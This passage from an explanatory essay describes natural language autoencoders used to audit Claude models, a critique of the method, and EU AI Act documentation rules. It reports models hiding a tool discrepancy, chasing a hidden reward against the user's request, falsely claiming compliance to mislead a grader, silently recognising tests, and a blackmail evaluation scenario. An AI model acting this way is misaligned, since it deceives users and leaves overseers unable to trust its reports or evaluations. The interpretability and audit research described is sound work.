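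The method starts with the activations at one point in a text, which are numbers taken from partway through the computation of the model under study. One modified copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives these numbers in place of a word and writes a short description. A second modified copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and is trained to rebuild the numbers with less error. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction.

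Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one and h̄ is the average of all activations. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The networks reached between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models, with Opus 4.6 the lowest. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average.

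The score doesn't require readable English, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training, during which they also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier style. Rewording the finished descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

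An auditor doesn't have to choose a question or concept in advance, as they would with a probe or an activation oracle. For instance, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its answer, and even before the word "vodka", the message's only plausible clue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the message into English from another language but left the answer untranslated.

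The descriptions also contain made-up details. For example, one may correctly identify a text's subject as Korean history but name a source that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

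### What the audits of Claude found

In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how features inside the network affect the output, confirmed that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's, but couldn't establish whether the model had meant to deceive.

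In another test, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that gave a reward of 0.2 points for an even one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the formula. The descriptions showed that its processing included the reward, the possibility of a test, and both odd and even answers.

Of the case studies, this one comes closest to revealing a trade-off, but the behaviour changed with small details of the wording and with the size of the reward. The researchers also couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service, so an outsider who tried to repeat the experiment would probably see nothing unusual.

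Anthropic also used the method on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the instructions prohibited macros, which are small stored routines. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program falsely stating that it had not. It gave no reason in its visible output, but the method's descriptions presented the false line as a way to mislead a grader. If those descriptions are right, training had taught the model to care about what a grader would notice, at least in that task.

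The largest set of tests looked for signs that a model knew it was being tested and didn't say so. This matters for every audit based on behaviour, since a model that recognises a test may show the priorities it thinks the testers want. In one of Anthropic's standard scenarios, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the testers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never questioned the scenario, but a description of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

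Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points in each conversation and flagged it if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's output never expressed suspicion. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. The share of flagged conversations usually fell when they made the test prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they changed the model's activations to make it more or less suspicious.

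These percentages aren't estimates of how often Claude believes it is in a test. Sampling more than 50 points would flag more conversations, and in the blackmail scenario the method flagged fewer conversations than the model's own words did.

All these findings are self-reports by the developer. Anthropic's staff chose the cases and ran the tests, and only they had access to the activations. They checked their interpretations with other methods and released their code, along with trained networks for several open models, so outsiders can test the technique on those models but not on Claude. The health-care study provides much stronger evidence because outsiders found the fault and the company then confirmed it.

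### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that it is right about what the activation does.

A description might have two parts, one saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other saying that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the original numbers. If so, someone could delete the second part, or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, with little or no loss in the score. The score depends on how close the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, and a description containing a false claim can still produce the right numbers.

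This is a particular problem for anyone looking for value commitments, because they are usually in the second part. For example, "The model is about to refuse" identifies a state, while "The model is refusing because it expects a grader to punish the answer" also attributes an aim to the model, and an overseer would want to know whether the model has that aim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more harm than deleting false ones, though the difference was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of those claims were about the text the model was reading, not what the model was doing with it. False claims related to the text also helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones did, as one would expect if the score depends on how closely a claim relates to the text rather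 than on whether it is true.

Stronger evidence comes from changing a description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the descriptions at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description to make it about "mouse" instead, and rebuilt the activation from both versions. They added the difference to the model's real activations at that point. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and ended it with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

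They did the same in the test with odd and even numbers, changing "rewarded" to "penalised". The model then gave odd numbers, as the user had asked, more often than it did after a random change. The edit contained no instruction to write an odd number, so its effect is harder to dismiss as putting a word into the model's output.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show the states affect what the model does. But adding the edited activation may have worked like adding "even numbers lose points" to the instructions. The model would have responded to the change in the same way whether the original state was a belief about reward, a record of the instructions, or just a tendency towards certain answers.

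If Opus 4.6 treats the formula as an instruction from the developer, it may simply be putting the developer above the user, which is close to what some published specifications require. If it pursues reward for its own sake, it will probably do so in other situations too, including ones where nobody would approve. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test the model in a range of settings where following the developer and collecting the reward lead to different actions.

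The evidence about hidden suspicion has the same gap. Making a prompt more realistic lowers the measure of suspicion, so some state inside the model responds to how artificial the prompt is. That state might be a belief that the conversation is a test, or it might only track whether the text looks like an exam question.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already advise treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld answer that this can't be done for hidden objectives in a real product, where nobody knows the truth. This seems too strong, because changing an activation and observing the result doesn't require knowing the truth beforehand. Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend routinely editing the part of a description about what a state does and testing whether the model responds as that part predicts. They also want reports to separate claims that identify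 a state from claims about its role, and to give the error rate among claims that people can check.

The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, which makes it impractical to cover every word of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor therefore has to choose which activations to examine and may miss the ones that matter. Agents using the method still identified the objective of the reward-model-pleasing model from the auditing games without seeing its training data, so the method can find more than incidental facts about a text.

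### What European law requires developers to write down

Outsiders learned about the health-care software because a hospital shared its data, and about X and Claude because the companies decided to publish. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some documentation. Its strictest rules cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide who is eligible for public health care.

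Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must prepare technical documentation. Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires this to cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of the different parameters, and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

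These rules would make a stated commitment easier to find, though not necessarily its consequences. The maker of the health-care software could have described its objective in one line as predicting total medical costs in the following year. The documentation must also report tests for discriminatory effects, but a test of whether the software predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients would have found almost no difference. The provider must explain trade-offs it made between technical ways of meeting the Act's requirements, but it doesn't have to calculate how much of one good the system gives up for another.

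Few people will see this documentation. The provider must keep it for ten years and show it to national authorities on request, and to an outside body where the Act requires one to assess the system. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documentation, and market regulators can demand the source code if they have no other way to check that a system complies. All of them have to respect trade secrets. The organisation that buys the system receives instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy and known risks. The public can read a short entry in an EU database for most systems in the listed fields. Someone turned down for a loan may be entitled to an explanation of the part the software played, but not to the file that states what the software optimises. In this respect, the Act requires much less openness than the Reward Reports described earlier.

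The AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include social media feeds. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to describe the main factors in their recommendations and give reasons for their relative importance, in terms users can understand. The largest platforms must also have a yearly independent audit and publish a report of it. In 2023, Narayanan saw these audits as a reason for hope, after Twitter had dismissed its transparency team and restricted researchers' access to its data. The law doesn't require X, formerly Twitter, to publish its numerical weights.

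Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, to document their training methods, main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. They must supply this documentation to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities on request. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter account of its capabilities and limits, and the public is entitled to a summary of the training content. Developers of open models can be exempt from some of these duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

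Developers of the most powerful models who sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice agree to tell the AI Office which principles a model should follow, how it should rank them, and on which topics it should refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and both already publish much of this information. They don't have to publish the reward models they used in training, so users have no right to find out how far those rewards match the published principles.
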